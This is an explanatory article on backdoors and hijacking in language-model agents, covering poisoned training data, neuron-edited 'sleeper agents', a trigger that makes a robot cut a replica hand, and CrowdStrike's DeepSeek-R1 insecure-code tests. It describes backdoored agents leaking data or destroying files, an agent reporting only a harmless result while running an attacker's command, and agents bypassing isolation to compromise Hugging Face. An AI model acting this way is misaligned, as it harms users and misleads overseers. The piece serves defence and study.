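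According to Pogorelec, Microsoft recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, running the code they write in an isolated environment, and restricting outgoing network traffic. It also recommends human approval for high-impact actions, such as running commands or changing permissions. Zeng and colleagues add that organisations should log commands, file changes and network connections.

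The log matters because the agent's own account may be incomplete. In an example from Syros and colleagues, the agent carries out both a harmless search and the attacker's command, then reports only the result of the search. A person who reads the final answer would see nothing wrong. People who have to approve every small step will probably stop reading the requests, which is a good reason to reserve approval for actions with serious consequences.

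Limiting a model's permissions does much less to prevent harm from what it writes. An isolated environment won't stop a backdoored model from putting a security flaw into a program that its owner later installs, or from giving a reader a false account of an event.

### Hijacked coding agents

Coding agents are attractive targets because they already have permission to run programs. Syros and colleagues studied attacks on two open models in three coding applications. The attacks aimed to make the agents leak a user's data, tamper with the user's system or destroy files, and their success rate reached 96.2%. A trigger can reach the agent in a file or a tool's output, so the user does not have to type it.

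*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* found that backdoors planted in the first stage of training survived all the later stages that turned the model into an agent. This partly answers a question that Souly and colleagues left open, whether poisoned pre-training data could make an agent take harmful actions. Doing so appears to require more poisoned data than making a model produce gibberish. The 92% success rate came from a model with 4 billion weights and poison in 0.1% of its training data. The backdoor with the 1.4% success rate came from 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish. That figure comes from a single training run, so it is only a rough guide.

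In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft warn that both poisoned datasets and poisoned models can let an attacker run code on a user's machine. A company that fine-tunes a clean model on someone else's data therefore has to check the data as well as the model.

### Slanted answers about a person or an event

A hijacked agent's command appears in a log, but a slanted answer may not be recognised as an incident. The ToxScreen laboratory models that produce negative output about one named person have a bias strong enough to measure easily.

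A subtler bias would be much harder to notice. Suppose a model normally gives negative answers about politicians 5% of the time, but 15% of the time about one of them. A reader who asks two or three questions can't detect this. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 140 answers about that politician and 140 about others. The others should have similar records, because a model may have good reasons to describe one person more negatively than another.

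Zeng and colleagues describe a 2023 demonstration in which the company Mithril Security edited an open model to state one particular falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The model performed normally on standard tests. People could download it, which made the demonstration more realistic than one confined to a laboratory, but it was still run by researchers.

### Robots that receive a changed plan

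Some robots use a language model to turn an instruction into a sequence of movements. *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn* (Patel, 2026) describes an experiment at Binghamton University with a mobile robot in an imitation kitchen. The robot normally went to a plastic apple and made a cutting motion. When the researchers added two letters to the instruction, the backdoored model wrote a different plan, and the robot made the cutting motion on a replica of a human hand.

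Adding the same letters to an instruction for an ordinary robot would not have this effect, which depends on the backdoor the researchers had planted beforehand. Rakin, one of the researchers, said an attacker would need to know the application and the model's architecture. But Rakin also pointed out that many robotics companies get their models from someone else, so they may not know how those models were trained.

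The researchers also developed a defence named PROTEA, in which a language model reviews each planned step in light of the previous ones. For example, throwing away a cardboard box is normally harmless, but not if the robot has just put someone's medicine in it. The model can judge the action without knowing the trigger. The researchers describe the defence as reasonably accurate, but its reliability is hard to assess because the university's announcement gave no detection rate.

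### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive terms

The examples so far come from models that researchers altered on purpose. In November 2025, CrowdStrike reported a similar pattern in DeepSeek-R1, a widely used Chinese model that it had not altered. The company gave the model 50 programming tasks in areas such as databases, web development and cryptography. It used 121 versions of the system message to state whom the code was for, combining different organisations, places and groups. This information was irrelevant to the tasks. CrowdStrike ran each prompt five times, or 30,250 runs per language model, and had another model rate the security of each program from 1 to 5.

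Without the added information, 19% of R1's programs were vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. Most of the programs still had no severe flaws, so the effect is much weaker than that of a typical planted backdoor. CrowdStrike describes the effect as a long-term average.

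The statistical evidence for this one comparison is modest. With 250 responses to each version of the system message, a difference of this size would give a p-value of about 0.03 if the responses were independent. About four of 120 comparisons would produce a result at least this extreme by chance, and CrowdStrike doesn't describe correcting for multiple comparisons. The overall pattern is more convincing than this one result, because the company found significant increases for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. A smaller model trained on R1's responses often showed even stronger biases.

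The automatic ratings are another possible source of error. On 85 randomly chosen responses, the rating model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy, measured against a person's ratings. Random mistakes would tend to hide a difference between the groups, but any mention of Tibet or Falun Gong in the program could have influenced the rating and created a difference.

R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, which Western models almost always fulfilled. In these cases, it wrote a detailed plan in its reasoning, often with pieces of code, and then refused in one sentence. CrowdStrike ran the open model without outside filters, so the refusals must have come from the model itself. The refusals are closer to an abrupt switch than the change in code quality is.

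Neither result shows that anyone planted a trigger. CrowdStrike said it lacked the information to determine the cause, and thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested that training the model to follow Chinese rules on political content may have given these words negative associations that then affected the code it wrote, which would be a form of emergent misalignment.

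Deliberate sabotage could produce the same figures, so more tests of the same kind can't settle the question of intent, though DeepSeek's training data and internal records might. Running the same prompts on versions of the model from different stages of training would at least show when the difference arose. Whatever the cause, users can follow CrowdStrike's recommendation to test a coding agent thoroughly in the setting where it will work, because generic benchmarks aren't enough.

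### Demonstrations and confirmed attacks

News reports and incident lists don't always separate experiments from attacks. The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an entry in its public monitor, classifies CrowdStrike's experiment as an "AI Incident" because of indirect harm. But the entry names no victim, and the harm it describes is mostly what could happen if people used the code. The experiment is good evidence of how the model behaves, though it provides little evidence that anyone has been harmed.

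Some confirmed attacks also resemble backdoors but involve no trigger inside a model. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) analyses malware that posed as an extension for Anthropic's coding agent, and uses "backdoor" in the older sense of hidden access to a computer. Zeng and colleagues mention two serious incidents involving AI agents, and by their description neither involved a planted trigger. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents bypassed their isolation during internal tests and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. In an earlier case, attackers used Claude Code to automate parts of a spying campaign.

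| Case | What it established | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Edited neurons | A few changed neurons can hijack an agent | Laboratory demonstration |
| Mithril Security's model | An edited model can be uploaded to a public hub and still pass standard tests | Public demonstration by researchers |
| Binghamton's robot | A trigger can change a robot's physical actions | Laboratory demonstration with props |
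| DeepSeek-R1 | Political terms can reduce the security of code from a widely used model | Test of a released model, cause unknown |
| Model files that run code when loaded | Attackers have used public hubs to spread malware | Real malicious files, but no trigger in the weights |

Pogorelec and Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, both report that Microsoft has not observed attackers using the neuron-editing technique. This is reassuring but not strong evidence that nobody has used it, because a backdoor has no observable effect until it meets its trigger. After it fires, investigators might blame an ordinary mistake by the model or a *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. They would have to examine the weights to find the real cause.

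To confirm an attack, investigators would therefore have to show that a specific input reliably produces the behaviour, that the original model doesn't respond the same way, and that somebody deliberately changed the weights or the training data. The DeepSeek case meets only part of the first condition.

### What each side needs to know

An attacker who plants a trigger starts with an obvious advantage, because the defender doesn't know what to look for. But the attacker also lacks important information:

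| | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger and target behaviour | Chooses both | Has to find or guess them |
| Weights | Has to change them, directly or through the training data | Has to inspect them, ideally alongside the original |
| Software and settings | Can study common applications, but can't choose what the victim uses | Knows them and can change them |
| Permissions | Depends on what the victim allows | Decides what to allow |

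Syros and colleagues point out that an attacker can learn most of what they need about popular coding applications by running them. But after publishing the backdoored model, the attacker no longer controls who downloads it, which software users connect it to or when the trigger appears. A defender who removes a permission from the agent may therefore defeat a backdoor without ever discovering it.

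An attacker who searches an untampered model for adversarial strings doesn't need to change the weights or persuade anyone to install a particular model, and can keep trying strings until one works. The defender can run the same search first, but finding one string doesn't rule out others. Comparing the weights with the original would reveal nothing, because they haven't changed. Monitoring the model and limiting its permissions therefore matter here too.

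### Who gains when a search method is published

A method for recovering planted triggers mostly helps defenders, because the attacker who planted a trigger already knows it. Publishing such a method carries some risk, because other people could use it to find a trigger that someone else planted in a popular model, and attackers learn what defenders look for. But without a published method, most users would have no way to check a model for planted triggers.

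Searches such as GCG favour defenders less, because they give attackers working strings that they didn't have before. Developers can use the same searches to test their models and improve their filters, but they benefit only if they can still update the copies that people use.

The neuron-editing work is a difficult case because Zeng and colleagues published an attack as well as ways to detect it. They report that Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.5, discovered the core weakness in February 2026. They shared it with security teams at Microsoft and elsewhere, then spent the following months studying it and developing defences before publishing in November. The case for secrecy is weaker because a coding agent made the discovery, and other people with a similar agent might find the same weakness and tell nobody.

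Their detection results also show that understanding an attack helps defenders. The two checks based only on the AI audits flagged 32% of clean models. Adding the three checks based on the mathematics of the edit lowered this to 10% without reducing the share of edited models detected. Outside researchers would have found those three checks harder to design without a description of how the edit works.

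Users get this benefit only if someone runs the checks. Attackers can use a published technique immediately, while most people who download a model will never inspect its weights. Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend that model hubs scan every model they host and show users its origin and audit status before they download it. This would protect many users who have never heard of the attack, but given the false alarm rates measured so far, hubs would also need people to review the alerts.
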